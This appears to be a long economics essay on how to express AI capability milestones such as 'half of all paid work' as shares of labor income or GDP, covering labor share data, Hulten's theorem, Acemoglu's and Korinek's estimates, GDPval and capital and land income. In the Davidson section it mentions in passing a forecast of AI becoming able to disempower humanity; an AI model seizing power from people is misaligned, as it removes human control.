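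The conventional estimate that labor receives 60 percent of GDP is probably several points too high for 2026. Even if all self-employed income counts as labor income, labor's share is only 56 percent of GDI. Reaching 60 percent would require reclassifying another $1.3 trillion as labor income, about a quarter of all corporate profits. Some of those profits do reward owners' work, but a quarter seems like a lot, because so much of the total belongs to large companies whose shareholders do not work there.

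### The fall since about 2000

Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve said in a November 2026 speech, as reported by EconoTimes, that labor's share stayed between 60 and 65 percent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. His figures are from the nonfarm business series, which Phillips charts back to 1947. In that series, labor's share peaked at 66.2 percent in 1960, has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010, and was 53.7 percent in the first quarter of 2026. It fell almost another point over the next three months. The share has fallen at least 7 points since 2001, worth about $1.8 trillion a year at the current size of the nonfarm business sector.

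Employee compensation fell from 53.0 percent of gross domestic income in 2021 to 50.9 percent in 2025, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income* (2026).

Barr listed three explanations from the research:

- Technology has reduced the demand for workers, as when a factory replaces welders with robots.
- Fewer companies dominate many industries. A company with little competition can charge more above its costs, so more of each sale goes to profit.
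- Workers have less bargaining power, and get a smaller part of whatever their employer earns.

Economists have trouble separating these factors because they can occur together. For example, a dominant company may also automate the fastest and have no union.

Barr attributed part of the decline to changes in how statisticians and taxpayers assign income to labor and capital, but said a downward trend remains after adjusting for them. Mislabeled income makes the measured labor share fall only if it grows as a share of total income. If dentists had always taken 60 percent of their earnings as profit, the measured share would be too low every year but would not fall. For mislabeling to explain the whole 7-point drop, about $1.8 trillion of pay must have moved into profit since 2001. That is more than a third of today's corporate profits, so measurement is unlikely to be the main cause.

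The more immediate cause of the past year's fall is that prices rose faster than unit labor costs. The labor share equals labor cost per unit of output divided by the price of that output. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that unit labor costs in the business sector rose 1.4 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while prices rose 4.7 percent. That difference cuts the labor share by about 3 percent, or 1.7 percentage points. Payments per unit to everyone other than workers rose 8.6 percent. Roytburg describes the inflation of that spring and summer as oil-driven, and a jump in oil prices can raise US producers' profits without changing who does the work. Part of the recent drop may therefore reverse.

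The decline began two decades before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so AI cannot have started it. By then the nonfarm business share had already been below 60 percent for more than ten years. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind the record low came mainly from a decade of ordinary automation, slower hiring and capital spending. It is less clear whether AI has added to the latest fall. Phillips mentions researchers who think it is already holding down pay. He also quotes JPMorgan's Michael Feroli, who found that the return on capital in nonfinancial corporations rose around the pandemic and has stayed high. That rise also began too early for current AI to have caused it.

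### Half of labor income, in dollars

A milestone of "half of labor income" ranges from $6.7 trillion to $10.0 trillion in the last column of the table, depending on how labor income is measured. The lowest threshold is based only on nonfarm businesses, and the highest is based on setting labor income at 60 percent of GDI. The difference of $3.3 trillion is about a tenth of the economy. Even among measures that cover all sectors and use actual data, the threshold ranges from $6.8 trillion for wages and salaries to $9.3 trillion for compensation plus all self-employed income.

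Karnofsky's threshold of "over 50% of total world wages", read literally and applied to the United States, would be $6.8 trillion. Including benefits raises the threshold by $1.4 trillion, even though the same people are doing the same work.

The choice of denominator does not affect these dollar thresholds. Half of employee compensation is $8.2 trillion whether compensation is 49.6 percent of GDI or 59 percent of national income. But applying one total's percentage to the other gives the wrong figure. Multiplying GDI by 59 percent, for example, gives labor income of $19.6 trillion, which overstates employee compensation by more than $3 trillion.

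For a milestone about paid work, $17.6 trillion is probably the best single figure. It covers government and nonprofits, and it includes benefits and some labor income for the self-employed. It is probably somewhat low, because it leaves out what owner-managers earn by working but take as profit.

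## If AI can do half of all paid work, how much of GDP is that?

Half of US labor income in 2026 is about $8.8 trillion, or 26.5 percent of the economy's total income of $33.2 trillion. That is the answer if "share of GDP" means the pay for the work divided by GDP. But people also use the phrase for two other quantities, which can be several times larger or smaller.

Suppose the insurance industry produces 10 of the toy economy's 100. It pays its staff 6, half of it for handling claims. A company builds an AI that handles claims as well as the staff, at two-thirds of the cost.

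- The pay for the tasks AI can do is 3, or 3 percent of GDP.
- The value added of the industry where those tasks occur is 10, or 10 percent of GDP.
- The rise in GDP when AI does the tasks is about 1 percent. Insurers save 1, and the people and equipment they no longer need can produce something else worth about that much.

A headline could call any of these figures the share of GDP that AI affects. The 10 percent is the least informative, because it depends on how statisticians define an industry. If they combined insurance with banking, the figure might double without any change in the AI. The 1 percent is an impact, so it occurs only if insurers use the AI and the former claims handlers find other work.

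### Converting between labor income and output

The conversion formula is a rearrangement of the one Korinek and colleagues use for a task's share of labor income:

share of output = labor share × share of labor income

At a labor share of 60 percent, half of labor income is 0.60 × 0.50 = 30 percent of output. Conversely, half of output is equal to 0.50 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 83 percent of labor income. Both results change noticeably with the labor share.

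| Labor share | Half of labor income, as a share of output | Half of output, as a share of labor income |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, as many models assume | 30% | 83% |
| 53%, the 2026 estimate that includes the self-employed | 26.5% | 94% |
| 49.6%, employee pay only | 24.8% | 101% |

In the last row, half of output ($16.6 trillion) is slightly more than employers pay all their employees ($16.5 trillion). An AI able to do every employee's job would therefore still miss a milestone set at half of output.

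The labor share in the formula has to cover the same kinds of pay as the percentage it multiplies. Arnon's finding that AI could affect 40 percent of labor income comes from a government wage survey that leaves out benefits and the self-employed. Forty percent of US wages and salaries is $5.4 trillion, or 16 percent of output, while 40 percent of all labor income is $7.0 trillion, or 21 percent. The higher figure is right only if benefits and self-employed income are as exposed to AI as wages. That is plausible for benefits, which usually go with a wage, but harder to judge for the self-employed, who include both translators and roofers.

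The formula also applies to one date at a time, because task weights shift once AI starts to change prices.

### How much GDP would rise

The economic gain from AI depends on how much money it saves as well as how much work it can do. Economists often estimate this gain with Hulten's theorem, which Charles Hulten published in 1978. Under the theorem, when the cost of a task falls slightly, total factor productivity (TFP) rises by the percentage fall in cost multiplied by spending on the task as a share of GDP.

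For example, suppose US firms spend $330 billion a year on bookkeeping, about 1 percent of GDP, and new software cuts the cost by 10 percent. That frees $33 billion worth of labor and equipment, so productivity rises by 0.1 percent. The estimate doesn't depend on where the freed labor and equipment go, because in an efficient economy a dollar's worth of either adds about a dollar of output wherever firms use it next. The theorem is less reliable when that isn't true, such as when bookkeepers stay unemployed or a monopoly charges far more than its costs.

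*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) applies a version of the theorem to AI. If AI works by making tasks cheaper, an economist can estimate its effect on GDP from the fraction of tasks it affects and the average cost saving on each. This estimate leaves out AI's other effects, such as creating new products.

Korinek and colleagues use the same approach and write the gain as a product of four numbers. In their middle scenario for the start of 2030:

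rise in TFP ≈ 0.60 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3 percent

- **0.60** is the labor share, which converts a share of labor income into a share of output.
- **0.30** is the share of labor income that pays for tasks AI can affect.
- **0.40** is how often firms use AI when those tasks come up.
- **0.45** is the saving each time they do, measured as a natural logarithm. It means that the cost falls to 64 percent of what it was, or equivalently that the same spending gets 57 percent more work done.

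The first three numbers multiply to 7.2 percent, which is the pay for the work that firms use AI to do, as a share of output. The fourth number converts that share into a productivity gain.

The formula gives the same result whether AI replaces a worker or helps one, provided the cost falls by the same amount. But the difference affects who gets the money. In the model, the whole gain goes to wages and the return to capital. If firms could add all the computers and buildings they wanted without driving up the cost of capital, the gain would go to workers, and wages would be 5.5 percent higher than without AI. In the scenario, capital is harder to expand, so the cost of using it rises by 4.6 percent and average wages rise by only 1.9 percent.

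The scenario's larger rise in GDP, 8.3 percent, comes mostly from a capital stock that is 13.8 percent larger than it would have been without AI. Capital earns about 40 percent of income, so the extra capital adds roughly 5 percent to output, on top of the 3 percent from productivity.

The formula can also give a rough estimate for mid-2026. Korinek and colleagues put the share of tasks affected at 14 percent, based on how people use Anthropic's Claude at work, and the rate of use at 10 percent, based on Census Bureau surveys of firms. They assume a saving of 0.35. The result is 0.60 × 0.14 × 0.10 × 0.35 = 0.003, a productivity gain of 0.3 percent, worth about $100 billion a year. The 14 percent is conservative because assistance is counted at half weight and the data are from late 2025.

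The saving is probably the hardest of the four numbers to estimate. Field trials and studies of leading firms support values of 0.30 to 0.45, but an estimate based on conversations with Claude was 1.6, which would mean getting nearly five times as much work done for the same cost.

### Why the formula is only an approximation

Hulten's theorem is exact only for very small changes. It weights the whole saving by the economy's initial spending on the task, but that spending changes as the task gets cheaper. How spending changes depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers and firms switch toward whatever has become cheaper.

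Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity at 0.5, so firms buy more of a task when it gets cheaper, but not enough to keep their spending on it from falling. A hospital that can process bills at half the cost will not want twice as many bills. With this elasticity, their production model implies a fairly simple formula for the cost of a unit of output, relative to its starting level:

cost of output = (Σ *s*ᵢ × √*c*ᵢ)²

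Here *s*ᵢ is a task's starting share of output and *c*ᵢ is its new cost as a fraction of the old one. In the middle scenario, 7.2 percent of output gets cheaper, falling to 0.64 of its old cost, and the other 92.8 percent doesn't change:

(0.928 × 1 + 0.072 × √0.64)² = 0.971

Output costs 2.9 percent less, rather than the 3.2 percent from the simple multiplication. The multiplication overstates the saving because the share of spending on tasks done with AI falls from 7.2 to 5.8 percent.

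A difference of 0.3 points hardly matters, but the approximation gets much worse when AI does a lot of work very cheaply. The table applies the same formula to an AI that does every instance of the tasks that make up half of all paid work, or 30 percent of output. It assumes that wages and the cost of capital rise at the same rate.

| Saving on each task | Rise in productivity, Hulten's theorem | Rise in productivity, exact formula |
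|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 3% |
| 36% | 14% | 13% |
| 90% | 100% | 58% |
| 99% | 298% | 88% |

The same capability milestone could therefore raise productivity by 3 percent or by nearly 90 percent. An AI that can do half of all paid work but is only slightly cheaper than people would barely change GDP. Even if the AI were free, productivity would only about double, because the other 70 percent of output would cost as much as before.

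The lower rows depend heavily on the elasticity. If it is 1, spending shares stay constant and Hulten's theorem is exact, so a 99 percent saving would quadruple productivity. If it is above 1, the gain would be larger. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. The value of 0.5 traces back to an estimate for three broad groups of occupations, which is weak evidence about how thousands of tasks fit together. The choice of elasticity has little effect on forecasts of a few percent but a large effect on forecasts of an economic transformation.

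### Acemoglu's 4.6 percent

Acemoglu's estimate has become a common reference point for people who expect AI to have small effects. It has three steps:

1. AI could affect tasks that earn 20 percent of labor income.
2. Firms will find it worthwhile to use AI for 23 percent of those tasks within ten years, which leaves 4.6 percent (0.20 × 0.23).
3. AI will cut the cost of those tasks by about 14 percent, which raises TFP by 0.66 percent over the decade, or about 0.06 percent a year.

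The 20 percent is a share of labor income, so the 4.6 percent should be one too. But Acemoglu's framework treats the 4.6 percent as a share of GDP, and in an essay for Fortune (2024) he calls it a share of "tasks in the U.S. economy". At a labor share of 53 percent, the pay for those tasks is only 2.4 percent of GDP. The tasks account for 4.6 percent of GDP only if the contribution of the offices, computers and other capital used with them is also counted.

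This doesn't distort the productivity estimate, because Acemoglu corrects for it in the third step. In Arnon's account of the method, the overall percentage saving is the percentage saving on labor multiplied by labor's share of the tasks' total cost. If labor is 55 percent of the cost, a saving of about 25 percent on labor is a saving of 14 percent overall. Acemoglu therefore counts capital in the second step, and in the third allows for the fact that AI doesn't make capital cheaper. Korinek and colleagues instead multiply by the labor share at the start. Their most cautious scenario gives 0.60 × 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.30, or 0.7 percent, almost the same as Acemoglu's result.

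Either order works as long as the labor share is applied exactly once. Multiplying the 4.6 percent of GDP by the 25 percent saving on labor omits the labor share and gives a gain of 1.2 percent, nearly double the right answer. Converting the 4.6 percent into 2.4 percent of GDP and then multiplying by the 14 percent applies it twice and gives about 0.3 percent, roughly half the right answer.

The larger doubts about the estimate concern its inputs, which rest on 2024 evidence about what AI can do and what firms save by using it. In the Fortune essay, for example, Acemoglu argued that doctors could benefit from AI in diagnosis only if models became much more reliable. In March 2026, Imas concluded in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that revised US data were beginning to show productivity gains from AI, although Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve suspect the gains have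 older causes.

### The Penn Wharton model's 40 percent

Arnon's analysis for the Penn Wharton Budget Model uses Acemoglu's method with higher inputs. Arnon estimates that 40 percent of GDP is exposed to AI, that firms will eventually automate just under 10 percent, and that AI will make GDP 1.5 percent higher by 2035. A reader could mistake any of these figures for AI's share of GDP.

The 40 percent figure relies on Arnon's assumption that exposed tasks make up the same share of GDP as of labor income. This is true only if exposed work uses as much capital per dollar of pay as the economy does on average, which seems unlikely. Arnon estimates that AI could automate 75.5 percent of the tasks in office and administrative jobs and 68 percent in business and finance, compared with 14 percent in factory production and 9 percent in construction and mining. An office clerk needs a desk and a computer,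 while a few technicians may run a refinery that cost billions of dollars. The average also includes houses and pipelines, which produce a lot of output with hardly any workers.

So 40 percent of GDP is probably too high. The pay for exposed work, 21 percent of GDP, is a safer figure because it doesn't require a guess about how much capital to include. The difference, 19 percent of GDP, is income that goes to the owners of capital and land or to the government in taxes.

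Arnon's longer-run projections show why the calculation still needs the labor share. Over the next two decades, he expects the part of GDP that AI affects to grow from 10 to about 15 percent, as more uses become profitable and the most exposed industries grow faster than the rest. He also expects the saving on labor costs to grow from 25 to 40 percent over the coming decades. Multiplying 15 percent by 40 percent gives 6 percent, but the model's productivity gain is nearly 3 percent by 2055 and 3.7 percent by 2075. Most of the difference arises because the 40 percent saving applies only to labor, which is just part of what the tasks cost.

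### Davidson's $10 trillion

Davidson attaches dollar amounts to his milestones in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks "could readily add" about $10 trillion a year to world GDP, and $3 trillion a year corresponds to about 6 percent of cognitive tasks. Dividing each amount by its percentage gives the base:

- $10 trillion ÷ 0.20 = $50 trillion
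- $3 trillion ÷ 0.06 = $50 trillion

That is his figure for labor pay, which he takes to be half of the world's roughly $100 trillion GDP. At a labor share of 50 percent, the share of GDP is half the share of work, so 20 percent of the work is 10 percent of GDP, and 6 percent is 3 percent.

But the $10 trillion is the pay for the work, and Davidson describes it as an addition to GDP. The pay and the addition to GDP are close only if AI does the work at almost no cost and the people who used to do it find other jobs about as productive. If AI saved 36 percent on each task, as in Korinek and colleagues' middle scenario, productivity would rise by about 4 percent, or $4 trillion. If the displaced workers found no other work, GDP might not rise at all, because AI would only be producing what they produced before. Davidson's figure is reasonable for an AI that costs very little to run, which he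 may well have had in mind, but it is near the top of the range of direct effects. The figure doesn't include any extra capital that people build in response, which could raise GDP further.

He also uses the conversion in reverse. When he wrote the post, he estimated AI's economic impact at under $100 billion a year and took this as a sign that AI could not yet readily automate even 1 percent of tasks. One percent of $50 trillion is $500 billion, so the argument leaves some room for error. Inferring what AI can do from what it has done is still risky. His definition of "readily" reduces the risk by counting only automation that is profitable and quick to set up. But firms may take longer than a year to notice a profitable opportunity, especially when the technology keeps changing.

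Davidson thought there was about a 15 percent chance that AI's impact would still be below $3 trillion a year when AI first became able to disempower humanity. That forecast compares an impact with a capability, so it would be a different forecast if the $3 trillion meant the pay for tasks AI could do, whether or not anyone used AI for them.

### GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests how well AI does the kind of work that professionals do at a computer. It uses GDP only to choose which parts of the economy to cover, so its scores aren't shares of GDP. It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US GDP. Within each sector, it selects the occupations with the highest total pay, usually five, from those where at least 60 percent of tasks are digital. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations together earn $3 trillion a year.

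GDPval selects sectors by value added and occupations by pay, and a sector's value added can have little to do with what its workers earn. Real estate is well above the 5 percent threshold because its value added includes the rent on buildings, including homeowners' imputed rent. The workers whose tasks GDPval tests in that sector include brokers, who earn only a small part of that total. An AI that could do everything a broker does would still not supply the buildings that the rent pays for.

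Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, 30 for each occupation. Other experts in the same occupation compare a model's work with a human professional's, without labels to show which is which. The model's score is the percentage of comparisons in which they rate its work as good or better. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original 2025 paper, scored 47.6 percent on a public set of 220 tasks.

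That is close to half of the comparisons, which is not the same as half of all paid work. The public set has five tasks for each occupation, so an occupation whose workers earn $10 billion a year in total counts as much as one whose workers earn $300 billion. The tasks are also easier to hand over than most work, because they come with full instructions and don't involve talking to colleagues, using a company's own software or doing anything physical. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to less than half their usual length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what it was supposed to do.

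A win rate can understate how much work an AI can do, because the AI's work can lose to an expert's and still be good enough to use. When other experts reviewed the tasks that GPT-5 had lost, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar".

GDPval is more useful for estimating the saving per task than a share of GDP. Patwardhan and colleagues value each task by multiplying the hours a professional needs by the median wage in the occupation, so their prices are based on labor income. The average task in the public set is worth $398. They found that GPT-5 produced its answers at about 1/474 of an expert's cost. But someone has to check the work, which takes nearly two hours on average, and redo it if it isn't good enough. Including those costs, using GPT-5 was only 1.18 times cheaper if the expert tried it once before taking over, and 1.63 times cheaper if the expert kept trying.

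On the logarithmic scale of Korinek and colleagues, those two ratios are 0.17 and 0.49, and their middle scenario, at 0.45, falls between them. Newer models should save more, because experts reject less of their work. But the calculation leaves out the cost of serious mistakes, which in medicine or law could cancel the savings from hundreds of successful tasks.

If the 1,320 tasks covered everything that people in the 44 occupations do, an AI that matched the experts on all of them could do work that pays $3 trillion a year. That is about a sixth of US labor income and a tenth of GDP.

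## Do the returns to capital and land count as work that AI must do?

A milestone about what AI can do should leave out the returns to capital and land, because most of this income isn't payment for anything anyone does. There are good reasons to care about total output, but they apply to milestones about AI's impact. The most common argument for treating capital income as work also involves counting the same work twice.

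### Owning is not working

The argument for leaving out capital income and land rent has two premises:

1. The milestone counts work.
2. Owning an asset is not work.

If both are true, income from ownership doesn't belong in the base.

The first premise fits OpenAI's charter, Karnofsky's jobs-and-wages route and Davidson's cognitive tasks, which all refer to work or tasks. It doesn't fit Karnofsky's loose definition or the Future Fund's, which describe a transformation and don't need a list of work.

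A claim that AI can do half of the economy's work is interesting mainly because people do that work now. Machines also do work in the everyday sense, and economists who divide production into tasks assign some tasks to capital. But if those tasks counted too, replacing an old pump with a new one would be the same kind of progress as replacing a lawyer with AI.

The second premise is true of ownership, but not of everything that statisticians classify as capital income, because owners often work as well. Suppose a woman inherits a warehouse that brings in $500,000 a year after repairs, and pays a manager $60,000 to find tenants and deal with them. AI might be able to do the manager's job. She receives the other $440,000 whether or not she does anything. If she managed the warehouse herself, $60,000 of her income would be payment for work, even though the national accounts would record all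 $500,000 as income from property.

If "economically valuable work" meant all the output that depends on the work, the same output would be counted several times. A whole building project might stop if a crane operator earning $80,000 a year stayed home, which suggests that the work is worth much more than its pay. But the project would also stop without the crane or the site, and crediting each of the three with the whole building would count it three times. Pay avoids this problem because it includes only the worker's share of the output. In a competitive market, it is also roughly what an employer would lose if one operator left and the rest stayed.

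### The ceiling on output thresholds

If the base is total output, AI that can replace every worker scores only labor's share of output, which is 60 percent in the toy economy and about 53 percent in the United States. AI could not reach a 75 percent threshold in either economy just by getting better at replacing workers. If the base is labor income, AI that can do all paid work scores 100 percent.

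AI can get past the ceiling only if it gets credit for the tasks behind capital income, and machines already do those tasks. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) describes a standard model in which, once there is enough capital, using people for any task that machines can do would be wasteful.

An output base must therefore treat old automation in one of two ways. Take a threshold of half of output in the toy economy, where labor receives 60, produced capital 32 and land 8:

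- If AI gets credit for existing machines, it starts at 32 and needs only 18 more. It would reach the threshold by doing 30 percent of paid work (18 out of 60). Pipelines, looms and warehouses would have supplied almost two-thirds of the total.
- If AI gets no credit for them, it has to do 83 percent of paid work (50 out of 60), or else take over jobs that machines already do well, such as moving gas.

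Counting tasks instead of income makes the problem worse. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) starts its simulations with machines doing 61 percent of tasks, a figure chosen so that labor would receive 66 percent of income. By a simple count, machines would meet a milestone of "half of all tasks" before any AI arrives, though capital receives only about a third of income.

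### The labor that goes into machines

The main argument for treating capital income as work is that people make capital goods. *ParrotRobot's Shortform* (2025), posts by an AI engineer on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of an MRI scanner, which often costs more than $1 million. Much of the cost is for a superconducting magnet, which takes specialized equipment to make. That equipment is expensive because suppliers produce few units and each one requires a lot of skilled work. Tracing the costs back far enough leads to labor, energy and natural resources.

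The toy economy shows how far this argument can go. Suppose the 32 that goes to produced capital only pays for replacing worn-out machines, and that making machines takes the same mix of labor, machines and land as making anything else. Then 100 of output contains 60 of direct labor, plus the labor used to make the machines, plus the labor used to make the machines that made those machines, and so on:

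60 + 0.32 × 60 + 0.32² × 60 + … = 60 ÷ (1 − 0.32) ≈ 88

Labor seems to account for 88 percent of output and land for the other 12. AI that could do all paid work would then appear to cover 88 percent of the economy instead of 60.

But workers in this economy earn only 60 this year, including the pay of everyone who builds this year's replacement machines. The extra 28 is the pay of people who built the existing machines in earlier years. It was part of labor income then, so adding it again now counts their work twice.

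Of the 100 that the economy produces, 32 replaces worn-out machines, which leaves 68 for people to consume. The 88 percent is labor's 60 divided by that 68. Tracing costs back through the machines therefore divides the same 60 by a smaller total, without adding any work for AI to do.

In practice, capital income also includes a return beyond replacement cost. The people who built an MRI scanner have already received their wages, so a hospital's profit from using it isn't delayed pay for them.

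ParrotRobot made the argument to forecast growth, and it works better for that purpose. If human-level skilled labor were free, MRI scanners and the equipment for making them would become much cheaper, and the stock of capital could grow at an unprecedented rate. Automating labor could therefore raise output by far more than one would expect from labor's share of income. That increase would be an impact of AI, but it would not change the share of work AI can do.

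### Profit and the whole economy

Another reason to include capital income is that profit can include pay for managing a business, as when a dentist takes most of her earnings as profit. Solow (2016), in a comment on research into the capital share, considers it impossible to separate labor income from the return to capital in unincorporated businesses. That is a good reason to treat any estimate of the split with caution, but not to count all profit as pay for work. If owners' management accounts for 3 of the 32 in capital income in the toy economy, labor income should be 63. Including all capital income would make the base 92, of which 29 would not be pay for work.

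People who care about economic transformation have a better reason to look beyond labor income. If AI could do every job, machines could build more machines without needing workers, and output might grow many times over. Land, buildings and equipment would all be part of that change. But people can track the change by measuring output directly. A list of tasks would still describe what AI can do, not how much the economy has changed, even if it included capital income.

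### What capital income pays for

Capital income is a mixture of several payments. For each of them, one can ask whether AI could do anything to earn it.

Part of the return to capital is a reward for waiting. Someone who puts $100,000 into bonds at 4 percent receives $4,000 a year for not spending the money. AI can choose the bonds, but that is an adviser's job, and the adviser's fee is labor income. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell expects AI eventually to do the investing, so that everyone who spends the same amount on advice gets equally good advice. Even then, the people who own the most capital in the long run would be those who start out rich, save a lot and take suitable risks. If an AI owned bonds, its interest would also come from owning them rather than from working.

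Capital income also compensates owners for risk. A bank charges a new restaurant a higher interest rate than it charges the government because many restaurants fail. AI might predict failures better than a loan officer can, and that would count as work, but someone still has to bear the risk of losing the money.

Depreciation is different because it pays for the work of replacing what wears out. *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share* (Rognlie, 2015) describes an industry that produces most of its output with short-lived software. Capital's share of income is high before subtracting depreciation but may be low afterward, because most of the returns ultimately go to the software engineers. AI could write the software, but the engineers' pay is already in labor income, so adding depreciation would count their work twice.

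Some profit comes from market power. The only pharmacy in a town might charge $15 for a medicine that would cost $10 if it had a competitor, and the extra $5 doesn't pay for any task. This part of profit can change a lot. Rognlie calculates how much US capital income outside housing is a normal return on equipment, structures and land, and treats the remainder as a possible markup over costs. The remainder explains most of the long fall and later rise in capital's share. With output as the base, a wave of mergers could move AI further from a milestone by raising profits at the expense of pay. AI that could do every job would then cover a smaller share of output, although neither the AI nor the jobs had changed.

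The last part is income from ideas. Inventing is work that AI could do, but companies pay researchers while they do the research. Later income from a patent depends on a legal right to exclude competitors. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) describes patents and copyrights as artificial scarcity, because any number of people can use an idea without using it up.

Producing new ideas is the one thing AI could do that labor income underweights. A drug may be worth a hundred times what its inventors earned, but an AI that could invent such drugs would be credited only with the inventors' pay. Including all patent income would fix this poorly, since most of it comes from inventions that already exist. Karnofsky's separate route for science handles the problem better because it depends directly on whether AI can do the research.

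### A factory, a wine cellar, a patent and a dam

The table applies this to four businesses, using made-up amounts. In each, only a small part of the income pays for work that someone does now.

| Business | Yearly value added | Pay for current work | What the rest pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated factory | $50 million | $2 million for technicians | Replacing robots, and a return for the owners |
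| Wine cellar | $1 million | $100,000 for cellar staff | Waiting, and the risk that the wine spoils |
| Patented drug | $1 billion | $80 million for production and sales staff | The right to keep competitors out |
| Hydroelectric dam | $100 million | $8 million for operators and engineers | Concrete, turbines and a good site on a river |

For the factory, the answer depends on when the work was automated. If robots replaced 300 machine operators in the 1990s, the robots' work doesn't count toward the AI milestone. If AI replaced the operators after the milestone's base year, their pay counts, because people still did that work in the base year.

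The wine is the clearest example of income without work. A bottle worth $10 when it goes into the cellar might sell for $20 ten years later, a return of about 7 percent a year. AI could monitor the temperature and decide when to sell, but aging is a chemical process that nobody performs. If AI discovered how to age wine in a week, the winemaker would need less capital, but the AI wouldn't have replaced a worker.

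AI could destroy capital income, such as the patent's, without taking it over. Suppose AI designed a rival drug that worked as well and didn't infringe the patent. The price would fall and most of the patent's income would disappear. AI would have done very valuable research, but no $920 million task would have passed from the patent's owner to the AI.

The dam's builders did their work decades ago and were paid then. If AI and robots could build a similar dam today, a labor base would count that ability through the pay of current construction workers. The income from the site, however, is land rent, because no construction crew can make a narrow gorge with a reliable river.

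### Land

The return to land is not payment for work. A vacant lot in a city center might earn $40,000 a year from parking just because of where it is. On a rented farm, the farmer is paid for the work and the landowner receives the rent, but the two incomes are harder to tell apart when farmers own their fields.

Land also differs from machines because nobody can make more of it. Korinek applies this test, whether more can be produced, to everything economists usually group together as capital. An advanced Nvidia chip cost around $60,000 in 2024, partly because factories could make only a limited number, but he was certain that the same computing power would be much cheaper within a few years. Land is harder to expand, although skyscrapers make better use of it and machines might eventually settle beyond Earth. By this test, the income from scarce chips is capital income, even if the shortage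 lasts for years.

Owning something in fixed supply doesn't guarantee an income, though. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models a fixed stock of computing equipment that becomes steadily more productive. If the equipment can easily meet all demand, the income from owning it falls toward zero. The income lasts only if the equipment continues to limit how much the economy can produce.

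### How much income goes to land

Estimates of land rent vary widely, mostly because they cover different things. In *The long run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, Eden and Kuruc put natural resources at about 3 percent of income in 2019. This figure covers underground energy and minerals, timber and farmland, but not the land under cities.

Urban land is the most valuable kind of land in the United States. *New Estimates of Value of Land of the United States* (Larson 2015), a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, valued all land in the lower 48 states at about $23 trillion in 2009, give or take about 10 percent. Developed land was 6 percent of the area but 51 percent of the value, while farmland was 47 percent of the area and 8 percent of the value.

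That $23 trillion is what the land would sell for, not what it earns in a year. Leaving out $1.8 trillion of federal land, most of which earns no market rent, gives $21.2 trillion. If a year's rent is 3 to 5 percent of the price, land earned $0.6 trillion to $1.1 trillion, or roughly 4 to 7 percent of GDP in 2009. That estimate includes the land portion of the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves.

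Most people pay for land through housing, but housing figures also include the buildings. *The Measurement of Housing Services* (2016) divides housing services into tenants' rent and homeowners' imputed rent, which together were about 12 percent of US GDP in 2014. Rognlie measures the income left to owners after depreciation. On average across seven large economies, capital income from housing rose from about 3 percent of private-sector income in 1948 to 9 percent in 2010. Capital's share outside housing was no higher in 2010 than in 1948. He thinks scarcer land and more expensive construction can explain most of the growth in housing's share.

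Land's share of income is much larger in some places and industries. Barker (2006) puts land rents in large US urban areas at 15 to 27 percent of personal income, a range far too high to apply to the whole country. *Measuring Factor Income Shares at the Sector Level* finds that land's share of US income is sizable in agriculture and services but small in other sectors.

For a milestone that covers the whole economy, 4 to 7 percent is the most useful range because it includes urban land. The 8 in the toy economy is slightly above that range. The range is rough, partly because buyers rarely pay for land and its improvements separately. For example, a farm's price includes its irrigation system, and Larson's values include such improvements.

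### What happens when land limits growth

Land was the most valuable input before the Industrial Revolution, and it could become so again if AI makes everything else plentiful. Korinek and Suh add a fixed factor, such as land or minerals, to their model and give it a constant 10 percent of income:

output = technology × (tasks done by people and machines)^0.9 × (fixed factor)^0.1

With technology held constant, each extra machine adds less than the one before, because there is no extra land or minerals to go with it. Eventually new machines aren't worth their cost, and growth stops. In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Wages peak after about 10 years, and by year 25 they have fallen to what a machine earns for the same work. Without a fixed factor such as land, wages rise forever at the same pace of automation.

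Trammell and Korinek use a similar formula but assume that technology keeps improving, so growth continues. Once machines can do all the work, capital grows as fast as output, and land is the only input that doesn't grow. The long-run growth rate is then:

growth of output = growth of technology ÷ land's share of income

Before full automation, with a constant population and a third of income going to capital, technology that improves by 1 percent a year makes output grow by 1.5 percent a year. With full automation, labor's share of income falls toward zero. If land's share is 5 percent, capital's rises from 33 to 95 percent, and the same improvement in technology makes output grow by 20 percent a year.

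The two models disagree about whether growth continues, but both assume that land's share of income stays constant, which requires an elasticity of substitution of 1 between land and everything else. If the elasticity is lower, land's share grows as other inputs become plentiful. The table shows the toy economy as the combined supply of labor, machines and AI increases while the amount of land stays fixed. Output starts at 1.

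| Supply of everything except land | Output, elasticity of 1 | Land's share | Output, elasticity of 0.5 | Land's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 8% | 1 | 8% |
| 10 times as much | 8.3 | 8% | 5.8 | 47% |
| 100 times as much | 69 | 8% | 11.2 | 90% |

With the lower elasticity, output cannot exceed 12.5 times its starting level. In the last row, AI could do every job and run every machine and still account for only 10 percent of output. An AI that had passed a threshold of half of output could later fall below it just because the economy had grown.

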